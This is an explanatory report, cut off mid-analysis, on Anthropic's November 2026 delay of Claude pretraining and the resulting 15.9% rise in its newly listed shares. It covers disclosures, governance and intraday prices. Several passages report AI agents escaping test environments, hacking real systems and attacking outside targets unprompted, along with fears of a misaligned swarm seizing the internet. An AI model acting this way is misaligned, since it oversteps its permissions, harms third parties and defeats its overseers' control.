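# How investors reacted to Anthropic's November 2026 delay of Claude pretraining

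## What Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026

On Monday, November 30, 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, said it had delayed training its next frontier model (one at or near the most capable level yet built) from November to January at the earliest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay on his website. He said he wanted the time to improve security and alignment (making an AI system act as its developers and users intend and within acceptable values). Anthropic's shares had been publicly traded for eleven days.

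Anthropic told its new shareholders that it would build its next AI model later than planned, though no law or regulator had forced it to. By the close of trading its shares had risen 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). People who want AI companies to slow down often assume that investors would punish any company that did so by choice, and the rise seems to be a counterexample. Whether it is a good one depends first on what Anthropic said, and press accounts from that day differ on this.

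### From pretraining to a product

A model such as Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with what a user types. Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, a program runs the model on an enormous amount of text and other data to predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve later predictions. This uses a large part of a company's computing power for weeks or months.

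A freshly pretrained model is not ready to sell. It can continue almost any text, but it follows instructions poorly and does not reliably refuse dangerous ones. Engineers therefore train it further, in large part by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favor whatever led to good results. Testers check it for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. Staff start using it in their own work, which the industry calls internal deployment. Engineers also add safeguards, including misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that scan conversations for signs that someone wants help with, say, a cyberattack. General release, when customers can buy access, comes last. The steps overlap and vary in length from model to model, but the first sale usually comes months after pretraining starts.

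Security affects when pretraining should start because anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without Anthropic's knowledge and train its safeguards out. A theft is also more serious the more capable the model is. Alignment affects the starting date because a model can do harm before it is released to customers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments and in some cases hacked real systems while pursuing an objective.

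### The delay and the measures around it

The essay is a sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Part 2 is more than 4,000 words long, and roughly a paragraph of it covers the pretraining delay.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces that paragraph on the forum LessWrong. In it, Amodei says that Anthropic wanted its alignment and security work to meet a stricter standard before it trained its next generation of models, so it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. He adds that the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. By contrast, the training pause that Anthropic disclosed around the start of September followed two incidents, as Nolan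 (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Although the November delay was described as "proactive", by Amodei's account the company had examined its defenses and found them short of what the next model would need.

Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one batch of models and would have spent the following weeks on the later stages anyway, in which case the pause mostly describes its normal cycle. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that if Anthropic were using such a public statement as cover, someone would blow the whistle. The chief executive of a listed company who misleads shareholders about something this important also risks lawsuits. The delay is therefore probably real, but it is harder to tell how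 much progress Anthropic lost.

The January date is not firm. Johnson quotes Amodei as ready to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." According to a footnote cited in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), smaller-scale research and development continues and will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The net loss should therefore be somewhat smaller than the calendar delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", given how close together the leading American companies are. He did not name the next model or give a firm launch date.

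Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. They come mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, the last of which keeps finished models running efficiently. This could easily matter more to a shareholder than the six-week delay, which happens only once, because the first group moved indefinitely. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Anthropic is also replacing outside components in its software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal.

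Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei described the wait as a small first step toward preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The rule is an experiment for now. It drew less attention than the pretraining delay, perhaps wrongly. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the 14-day wait would do more than the pretraining delay to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities, provided Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development.

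### Training later is different from releasing later

Amodei's essay mentions a separate delay, which much of the day's coverage conflated with the pretraining delay. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while staff continued testing it and strengthened monitoring and controls.

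Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Anthropic has pushed back training, but the story's headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to release instead. Johnson mistakenly applies the six weeks to the model's public release. Eadicicco (2026), in CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, leads with the release pause, which is real but separate from the pretraining delay. Readers who see only the headline of Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, might think that a new Claude will go on sale in January, but that is when Anthropic hopes to begin the first stage of making one.

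The two delays matter differently in explaining the share price. The pretraining delay affects a product that was many months from earning anything, and Amodei gave a rough length for it. The release pause affects models much closer to sale and lasts until the classifiers are good enough, which could take any amount of time. The release pause would have seemed more likely to frighten investors. Yet the shares rose, even though a trader who read only the *Fortune* headline would have thought Anthropic was holding back its next product at the point of sale.

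Neither measure took anything away from existing customers. Rojas lists the models that stayed on sale: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released on November 9, along with Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The newest models were three weeks old when the essay appeared, so customers had recent products to use while they waited.

### What Amodei asked of lawmakers

A large part of the essay proposes federal legislation built on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. They would also have to submit their models to testing by government agencies or licensed outside organizations, and give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have. They would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model in research on its successors. The government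 could block the training or deployment of models that cross capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic already does some of this. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as the outside evaluators now working inside the company. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, had reported some weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. But Amodei's 14-day wait is much shorter than the period he would write into law.

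The proposals would add to Anthropic's legal burdens without giving it legal protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for harm. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable." Deutscher reports that a few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published a post on many of the same topics and wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its own next flagship model.

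### The company that investors had bought

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 under the ticker ANT, selling shares at $83 each and raising $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* describes this as the largest initial public offering in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, but the price had fallen to around $95 by mid-afternoon. Because of weekends and Thanksgiving, November 30 was only the seventh day of public trading, so there was very little history from which to judge what a normal day was for the stock.

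Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. They can openly weigh safety against profit, whereas an ordinary corporation's board would be expected to defend delaying a profitable product for the public's sake as good for shareholders in the long run. The law does not specify how much profit to give up, and Anthropic's legal form did not require this delay. But anyone who paid $83 for a share was investing in a company whose board could lawfully make such a decision, and whose chief executive had called two months earlier for AI companies to slow down.

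That matters because a share price already reflects what investors know and expect. Suppose they think a delay would take 2% off the company's value, and they put the chance of one at three in four. The price is then already about 1.5% lower than it would otherwise be, and it should fall only another 0.5% when the delay is confirmed. If they had feared a four-month delay and learn it will be six weeks, the price should rise, even though a delay is bad for profits. Real markets follow this rule only roughly, and a newly listed stock may follow it less closely than most. According to the time stamp on Lotz's report, the essay was public shortly after 9 a.m. in New York, before trading opened at 9:30, so investors had all of Monday's session to respond, though it's a separate question how much of the essay was news to them.

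## What investors had already been told

Five weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it might slow its own work for safety reasons and had already done so at least once. How much they learned on November 30 depends on whether that earlier delay was the same pretraining delay, and on what they had concluded from Amodei's other statements that autumn.

### The delay in the prospectus

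A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator. Most of the form is the prospectus, a legal document that describes the company's business and risks. Anthropic submitted a confidential version in June and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. It kept revising the form and published its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, two days before trading began.

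According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), published on the day of the October filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights, and its intellectual property generally, from theft. Anthropic did not name the model, say when the delay occurred or tell investors whether its launch schedule had changed. It acknowledged that such interruptions could delay revenue and weaken its competitive position.

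EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), published on listing day, reports two further warnings from Anthropic. The first was that safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than its competitors' and affect revenue growth. The second was that its directors' duties to the public could conflict with shareholders' financial interests and so affect the value of the Class A shares it was selling. Anthropic described the source of this potential conflict on the cover of its prospectus. As a public benefit corporation, it has duties that extend to people its conduct materially affects. The cover also gave its public purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good.

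The warning was public but easy to discount. Such warnings appear in a risk section that runs to 90 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the section also lists the company's relations with the Pentagon and damage to Amodei's reputation. Companies write these lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and experienced investors skim them. Investors could learn more from the pretraining delay, which had happened, than from the entries in the list, most of which describe what may happen.

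Two days after the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" (Mowshowitz, 2026). If other readers took the filing the same way, they knew about one delay but did not expect many more.

### One delay or two

Anthropic may have been describing the same delay in October and in November. The table compares the October disclosure, as Radar Digital and EconoTimes reported it, with the paragraph of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym reproduced.

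| | Prospectus, October 26 | Essay, November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks |
| Dates | None | From November to January |
| Reason | Protecting weights and intellectual property from theft | Protecting weights, and improving alignment |
| Model | A new frontier base model, unnamed | Anthropic's "next model," unnamed |

The lengths are compatible, since six weeks is more than a month, and theft of the weights is a reason in both. There is also a legal reason to think there was only one delay. Anthropic's registration took effect on November 18. If the company had already decided by then to delay its next model, its lawyers would have wanted the prospectus to cover the decision, and the October disclosure would have done that reasonably well.

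The dates fit less well. Amodei described a delay of at least six weeks that ends in January at the earliest. Six weeks before January 1 is November 20, so Anthropic had probably planned to start in the last third of November. If it had planned to start in the first week, Amodei could have claimed more than eight weeks. On October 26, Anthropic would therefore have been writing in the past tense about a start date that was still almost a month away. In both press accounts, the October disclosure sounds more like it describes a wait that was already over, though people also say they have delayed something when they have only rescheduled it.

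An earlier delay to pretraining is plausible. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that in late August, Anthropic assigned some pretraining researchers to safeguards and security after its models had broken into real computer systems during testing. That could easily have held up a pretraining run. The training pause that Anthropic disclosed around the same time is a less likely cause, because it affected reinforcement learning, and Radar Digital reports it as a separate item in the prospectus. Anthropic may even have delayed the same model twice, first into November and then into January.

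The public evidence does not settle whether there was one delay or two. If there was one, investors had known most of it since October, and the November 30 news added perhaps two weeks and an approximate end date. If there were two, Anthropic had held back frontier pretraining twice within a few months, and shareholders could reasonably expect it to happen again. That would be worse news for profits, and it would be harder to explain the 15.9% rise in the share price by saying that investors already knew.

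### What Amodei had said he would do

The September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to less than its title suggests. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because models were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked outside targets including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

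Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He added that pacing did not mean halting training, and that a coordinated version would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

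A shareholder could find that reassuring. Outside evaluators cost little, and Anthropic would take on the larger expense of slowing down only when its rivals slowed down too. Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that pacing was "not something they will do on their own." He said the core of Anthropic's business plan was "closing the loop," or using its models to build better models, and noted that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

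Given what investors had already been told, the November 30 news was a surprise. Anthropic was delaying its next model before any agreement or law required its competitors to do the same, and the 14-day wait slowed the loop its plan depended on. OpenAI described a similar step hours later.

Other statements suggested the opposite. On listing day, according to EconoTimes, Amodei said Anthropic would not let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development. The timing made the statement highly visible, but it was easy to make and too general for investors to use in a forecast. At the start of September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down." He was speaking as a safety advocate, but investors might well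 want the same thing, because the cost of a known limit on development is much easier to estimate in advance than the cost of one that depends on a chief executive's judgment of whether his company is ready.

### What was new on November 30

Anyone following Anthropic would have known of precedents for some of the measures in the November essay. Axios reported on September 1 that the company had moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and that product teams had stopped developing new features in the meantime. Moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work in November was therefore not a new kind of decision, but it involved different staff. The earlier group mostly built products around existing models, whereas Rojas describes the later one as coming from the teams "dedicated to pushing the frontier."

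The release pause also had a precedent. In August Anthropic published a risk report on its models, including a stronger unreleased one it called Model 2, and wrote that it had no current plans to release that model externally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident than before in its risk assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' abilities. But shareholders had no reason to infer a general pause from this, since the decision covered only one model and Anthropic later released two others, on November 9.

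Other parts of the announcement had no clear precedent:

- the January date;
- alignment as a reason to hold back pretraining;
- Amodei's readiness to wait beyond January;
- the 14-day wait before using a new model in capabilities research.

Of these, only the date was clearly good news for someone who cared about profits. In October investors had learned of a delay with no dates attached. Now they had a rough end point, though Amodei's readiness to extend it made it less certain. The alignment reason was probably bad news. A company can list the security measures it needs and check when they are in place, but researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned well enough, so a delay for alignment could drag on. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it, will recur with every model that advances the frontier.

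What investors already knew can explain why the shares did not fall much. A large rise needs another explanation, such as relief that the delay was shorter than investors had feared, a belief that the extra caution was worth money, or news unrelated to the essay.

### Who can stop a delay

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had "a novel capital and corporate governance structure." Each Class A share has one vote. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company that the seven co-founders set up, has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, so the other shareholders cannot outvote the founders on those matters even if they all vote together. The Class F share gives no claim on profits, and the founders keep this majority even if they sell most of their other stock.

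The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help keep the company to its public purpose, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors through its own class of stock, Class T. The founders' 50.1% majority applies only to the remaining seats. The Trust's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to know about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise.

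Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust is what makes Anthropic willing to delay a model. In his reading, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and they will largely run the company until enough of them have left. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. So for now, a decision to delay probably rests mainly with Amodei and his co-founders. They answer to a board, but public shareholders had no part in choosing most of its members.

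A shareholder who disliked the November delay had few remedies. The usual threats to a listed company's managers are activist funds that campaign for new directors and hostile bidders that buy a majority of the votes, but neither can succeed here without the founders' support. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over the balance its directors strike if they own at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But directors generally meet that duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and do not decide something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Delaying a training run by six weeks to prevent theft of the weights would easily meet that standard.

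Investors' only remaining option is to sell. A low share price would eventually hurt Anthropic, because it will need to raise more money to pay for its computing commitments. But Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, so investors could not have pressured the company into changing course soon. Since they cannot block future delays, they have to allow for them when deciding what to pay for shares. Some had this in mind before the announcement. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026), published on November 23, lists the governance structure among the things that could push the shares down further.

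### Who bought the shares

Warnings of this kind also change who owns a company. Suppose ten investors would each pay $100 for a share in an AI company that never slows down. If the company delayed a model, five would pay $10 less and the other five would not mind. The company has five shares to sell and warns everyone that a delay is coming. The five who would not mind outbid the rest and pay close to $100. When the company confirms the delay, the price does not move, because the investors who would have sold never bought the shares. Yet a poll of all ten would show that the delay lowered what they would pay for a share by an average of $5.

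Anthropic's offering was similar. It sold only a small part of the company, so it needed only a small part of the world's investors. Anthropic (2026) reported a final total of 1.127 billion shares when the offering closed on November 20. At $83 each, that is about $94 billion, or some 6% of the $1.5 trillion at which the offer price valued the company. Anyone who thought safety would cost the company too much could buy something else. Those who took part had access to the prospectus, and many had presumably heard Amodei's views as well.

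This filter was imperfect. Few people who buy a famous new stock read 90 pages of risk factors, and once trading began, anyone could buy the stock for any reason, including to resell it the next day. Investors who dislike delays can also affect the price without having owned the stock, by betting against it or by declining to buy when others sell. And a shortage of unhappy sellers explains why a price holds up, but not why new buyers would pay 15.9% more on Monday than on Friday.

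Selection matters more if one applies the episode to other companies. Shareholders in Meta or in Alphabet, which owns Google, mostly bought into an advertising business whose directors had no legal duty to weigh humanity's interests against shareholders' interests. If either company chose to delay a frontier model, its investors would be reacting to a kind of decision they had never agreed to.

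## How the shares moved

Anthropic's shares fell for most of their first week of trading and had begun to recover before Amodei's essay appeared. The price moved so much from day to day that a 15.9% rise was less unusual than it would have been for an established company of similar size.

### The daily record

In the table, "about" marks a price calculated from reported percentages, and a dash marks an opening price that press reports did not give. The market was closed on November 26 for Thanksgiving.

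| Session | Open | Close | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thu, Nov 19 | $111.50 | $97.17 | +17.1% (from the $83 offer price) |
| Fri, Nov 20 | – | $88.91 | −8.5% |
| Mon, Nov 23 | $93.37 | $87.64 | −1.4% |
| Tue, Nov 24 | – | $81.91 | −6.5% |
| Wed, Nov 25 | – | about $82.79 | about +1.1% |
| Fri, Nov 27 | – | about $91.88 | +11.0% |
| Mon, Nov 30 | $96.63 | $106.45 | +15.9% |
| Tue, Dec 1 | – | above $106.45 | up |
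| Wed, Dec 2 | $106.65 | $111.78 | +5.0% over two sessions |
| Thu, Dec 3 | – | about $121.04 | +8.3% |
| Fri, Dec 4 | – | $114.44 at 9:47 a.m. | −5.5% at 9:47 a.m. |

Sources give two closing prices for November 20. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Came Within 5 Cents of Its $83 IPO Price*, published 17 minutes after trading ended, gave $88.30. InTickers' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Analysis*, dated two days later, gave $88.91. The later figure is probably the official one because it matches the 1.4% fall on Monday, November 23, reported in *Anthropic大跌6.5% 上市后首次跌破IPO发行价* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Bloomberg. That Monday's close of $87.64 is 1.4% below $88.91 but only 0.7% below $88.30.

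EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports the gain for Monday, November 30. The shares closed that day at $106.45, so Friday's close was about $91.88. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports Friday's gain, which puts Wednesday's close, the last before Thanksgiving, at about $82.79. The shares therefore rose slightly on Wednesday, which is consistent with the three consecutive gains through Monday reported in AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

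That headline is true only of closing prices. The shares traded as high as $115.10 on their first day, and someone who bought in the first trade, at $111.50, was still down 4.5% at the end of November 30.

The lowest price of the first two weeks was $73.85, 11% below the offer price. It almost certainly came on Wednesday, November 25, because *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) gives a low of $75.61 for Tuesday, and the shares were rallying on Friday. They gained 30% between Tuesday's close and the following Monday's. About two fifths of that dollar gain came before anyone outside Anthropic could have read the essay.

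The shares had only five close-to-close changes before Monday, November 30, which makes a weak baseline. Ignoring direction, those changes averaged 5.7%. Monday's rise was nearly three times that and the largest so far, but the previous session's rise had been almost twice the average.

### November 30, hour by hour

Lotz's report is time-stamped shortly after 9 a.m., so the essay was up by then and may have been posted somewhat earlier that morning. Traders therefore had at least 20 minutes or so to read it before the regular session. Nolan, in a *Fortune* story published at 10:33 a.m., also puts the announcement before the jump at the open.

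Press reports give five readings of the price during the day. Two of them are percentages, converted here into dollars from Friday's close.

| New York time | Price | Gain since Friday's close |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m., official open | $96.63 | 5.2% |
| First hour | about $98.31 | roughly 7% |
| Midday | about $100.98 | 9.9% |
| By 1:27 p.m. | $102.32 | 11.4% |
| 4:00 p.m., close | $106.45 | 15.9% |

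The opening price, the midday figure (originally from the Associated Press) and the $102.32 all come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026). EconoTimes called $102.32 the closing price, but it published the story at 1:27 p.m., with two and a half hours of trading left. Treating that price as the close understates the day's gain by more than four percentage points. The outlet did the same on December 3, when it reported a "finish" of $119.68 at 1:01 p.m. The figures are still useful as mid-session readings.

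Friday's close and Monday's open are enough to split the gain in two. The shares rose $4.75 between Friday's close and Monday's open, which is 5.2%. From the open to the close they rose another $9.82, or 10.2% of the opening price. The two percentages compound, since the second applies to a higher base:

1.052 × 1.102 ≈ 1.159

So about a third of the $14.57 rise had happened by the opening trade, and about two thirds came afterward.

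Nolan's figure of roughly 7% "when the market opened" implies a price near $98.31, which is $1.68 above the official open. Nasdaq sets the official open in an auction that matches waiting buy and sell orders at a single price. Nolan may instead have used a trade from a few minutes later, since this stock could easily move 1.7% in that time, or a quote from just before the open. The difference matters little here, because the remaining gain measured from $98.31 is 8.3%, still more than half of the total in dollars.

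### What the timing can show

Up to early afternoon, the shares had not traded below $95.70 in the regular session, which was 4.2% above Friday's close. This fairly firmly rules out the possibility that shareholders sold when they heard of the delay and bargain hunters then pushed the price back up, although a brief dip in the thin trading before 9:30 remains possible. The essay could also have kept the shares from rising further, but price records alone can't show that.

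The essay's share of the rise is harder to determine. The 5.2% gain at the open reflects everything investors heard between 1 p.m. on Friday, when the shortened holiday session ended, and 9:30 a.m. on Monday, including rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in codebreaking. Prices from just before and just after the essay was published would separate its effect from that of the other news, but the press accounts do not include them. The essay's immediate effect could also have been larger than 5.2%, if bad news over the weekend offset part of it.

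Anthropic's shares had also opened with a gain of almost that size a week earlier. On November 23, they opened at $93.37, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). That was 5.0% above the previous close, but they lost the whole gain and ended the day lower. On November 30, by contrast, buyers kept pushing the price up after the open.

If traders had absorbed the essay by 9:30, the opening price already reflected it, and the two thirds of the day's rise that came after the open needs another explanation. But they may well have taken longer, because the essay is long, several early headlines confused training with release, and many investors probably learned of it only from news stories published during the session. Later, probably while the market was open, OpenAI posted about a similar step of its own. That post gave shareholders who worried that Anthropic would fall behind its main rival a reason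 to pay more for the shares.

But the climb looks oddly steady for a reaction to one piece of news. The price rose by about 1.5% an hour between the open and the 1:27 p.m. story, and by about 1.6% an hour from then until the close. There are too few readings to rule out sudden jumps in between. Still, professional traders compete to act on news first, and they can understand within seconds that a company has delayed its next model. It would be surprising if they were still working out what that meant well into the afternoon. Other technology shares were also rising, and a steady climb looks more like broad buying than a response to one announcement.

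The shares adjusted faster than that on December 3. *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), a flash report from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, put them up 6.3% less than four minutes after the open. They closed up 8.3%, so about three quarters of the day's gain came almost at once, compared with a third on November 30.

The timing is therefore consistent with investors liking the essay a little, or not minding it, while also buying Anthropic shares for other reasons that day. They may instead have liked it a lot but taken time to absorb it, though that seems less likely. The timing does not support the idea that the delay alarmed them.

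### The gain in market value

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and reports on Anthropic use two share counts. The basic count includes only shares that exist now. The fully diluted count adds those that Anthropic would have to issue if, for example, employees exercised all their stock options and received all the shares promised to them. At a price of $91.24, BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) valued the company at $1.2 trillion on the basic count and about $1.7 trillion on the fully diluted count, which implies about 13 billion and 18 to 19 billion shares respectively.

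Faisal, citing Dow Jones Market Data, reports a market value of $999.5 billion at Tuesday's low of $75.61, which implies a basic count of 13.22 billion shares. Before trading began, StockAnalysis' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Price, Chart & News* listed 13.09 billion. The difference is most likely the extra stock Anthropic sold when the offering grew from 980 million shares to 1.127 billion. That increase of 147 million is exactly 15% of the original number, the usual size of the option that lets underwriters buy more shares. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed 7.58 billion shares on the first day of trading. That number does not fit the $1.27 trillion market value beside it and probably covers only one class of stock.

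On the basic count of 13.22 billion shares, Anthropic's value rose on November 30 from about $1.21 trillion to $1.41 trillion. Of the gain of about $193 billion, some $63 billion had come by the opening trade and $130 billion came during the session. On the fully diluted count, the gain would be around $265 billion. The diluted count is useful for judging the price of the whole company because it includes employees' claims to shares. The market values that follow use the basic count, which is simpler and better documented for a one-day change. The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.10 trillion on the basic count and at the more familiar $1.5 trillion on the diluted count.

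The $193 billion rise in Anthropic's market value that Monday is a fair measure of how much richer shareholders became on paper, but it was not money put into the company, and a small group of buyers and sellers set the price behind it. According to EconoTimes, about 145 million shares had changed hands by early afternoon. That was 1.1% of the company's shares, worth about $14 billion at roughly $100 each. Market value applies the price of the latest trades to all the other shares, most of which belong to founders, employees and early investors. Lockup agreements keep such insiders from selling for a time after a listing, usually 180 days, as Phillips notes.

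### Whether the gain lasted

The shares kept rising after Monday, which suggests that investors had not simply got carried away that day. A headline from 每日经济新闻 reports another record close on Tuesday, December 1. On Wednesday the shares opened at $106.65, just above Monday's close, and reached $112.71 within an hour, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) puts Wednesday's close at $111.78, slightly above the $111.50 that buyers paid in the first trade, and Thursday's high at $123.18.

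每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reports that the shares closed at a record high on Thursday. The closing price works out to about $121.04, 14% above the close on the day of the essay.

On Friday, December 4, the shares touched $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m., according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). That was a fall of nearly 8% in at most 17 minutes. *Fortune* wrote that day that the stock was about 45% above its offer price, or around $120. That figure may be Thursday's close, rounded, or the price may have recovered during Friday's session.

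Even at $114.44, the shares were 7.5% above their November 30 close. This is weak evidence against the view that Monday's buyers had misread the essay and soon changed their minds. It is weak because the later prices also reflect later news, and a stock that can lose 8% in a quarter of an hour could have lost Monday's whole gain, or doubled it, for reasons unrelated to when Anthropic trains its next model.

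## Other causes of the rise

Anthropic's shares might well have risen on November 30 even if Amodei had published nothing. Technology shares were recovering from a bad month, and traders had spent the weekend sharing a rumor that an AI company had broken a widely used form of encryption. Economists use event studies to separate a share's response to news from its response to the wider market. The method works badly for a company that had listed only eleven days earlier, but it can still show how much of the rise the market explains and how large a move in this share must be to be meaningful.

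### How an event study works

An event study compares what a share did on the day of the news with what it would probably have done otherwise. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The part in parentheses is the expected return. β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, so a share with a β of 2 tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move, and is normally close to zero.

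Researchers estimate α and β from trading before the news, often over 100 to 250 days, so that the news can't affect the estimates. They plot the share's daily return against the market's, then fit the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The slope of the line is β, and its height where the market return is zero is α.

No share's returns fall exactly on its line, even on quiet days. The standard deviation of their distances from the line shows how large the estimate's error usually is. Suppose a share has an α of zero, a β of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2%. The market rises 1% and the share rises 7.5%. The expected return is 1.5%, so the abnormal return is 6%, or three standard deviations. If the distances follow a bell curve, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 370 trading days. Researchers conventionally call a result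 statistically significant if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, which would happen by chance about one day in 20.

The method removes only the effect of market-wide movements. The abnormal return still combines the effects of everything specific to the company, so researchers try to pick days with only one piece of company news.

### The result for November 30

Anthropic had far fewer than 100 days of trading, and its first few sessions give contradictory estimates of β. On Monday, November 23, the shares fell 1.4% while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 rose 4.7%, according to Sirois's *If Anthropic Does This It Could Reach $130 By Year End* (2026). The Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest nonfinancial companies on the exchange, rose about 6%, according to the market summary on 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tradr launches ANTT and ANTZ* (2026). The next day the index fell about 3% and Anthropic fell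 6.5%. The shares seemed unrelated to the market on Monday but seemed to move twice as much as it did on Tuesday. A line through those two points has a β of 0.56 and an α of −4.9%, which implies that the shares would fall about 5% every day the market is flat.

Setting α to zero and trying several values of β is more sensible. A share with a β of 1 moves with the market, a β of 2 is common for young technology companies, and a β of 3 would be extreme. On November 30 the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% and the S&P 500 rose 0.64%.

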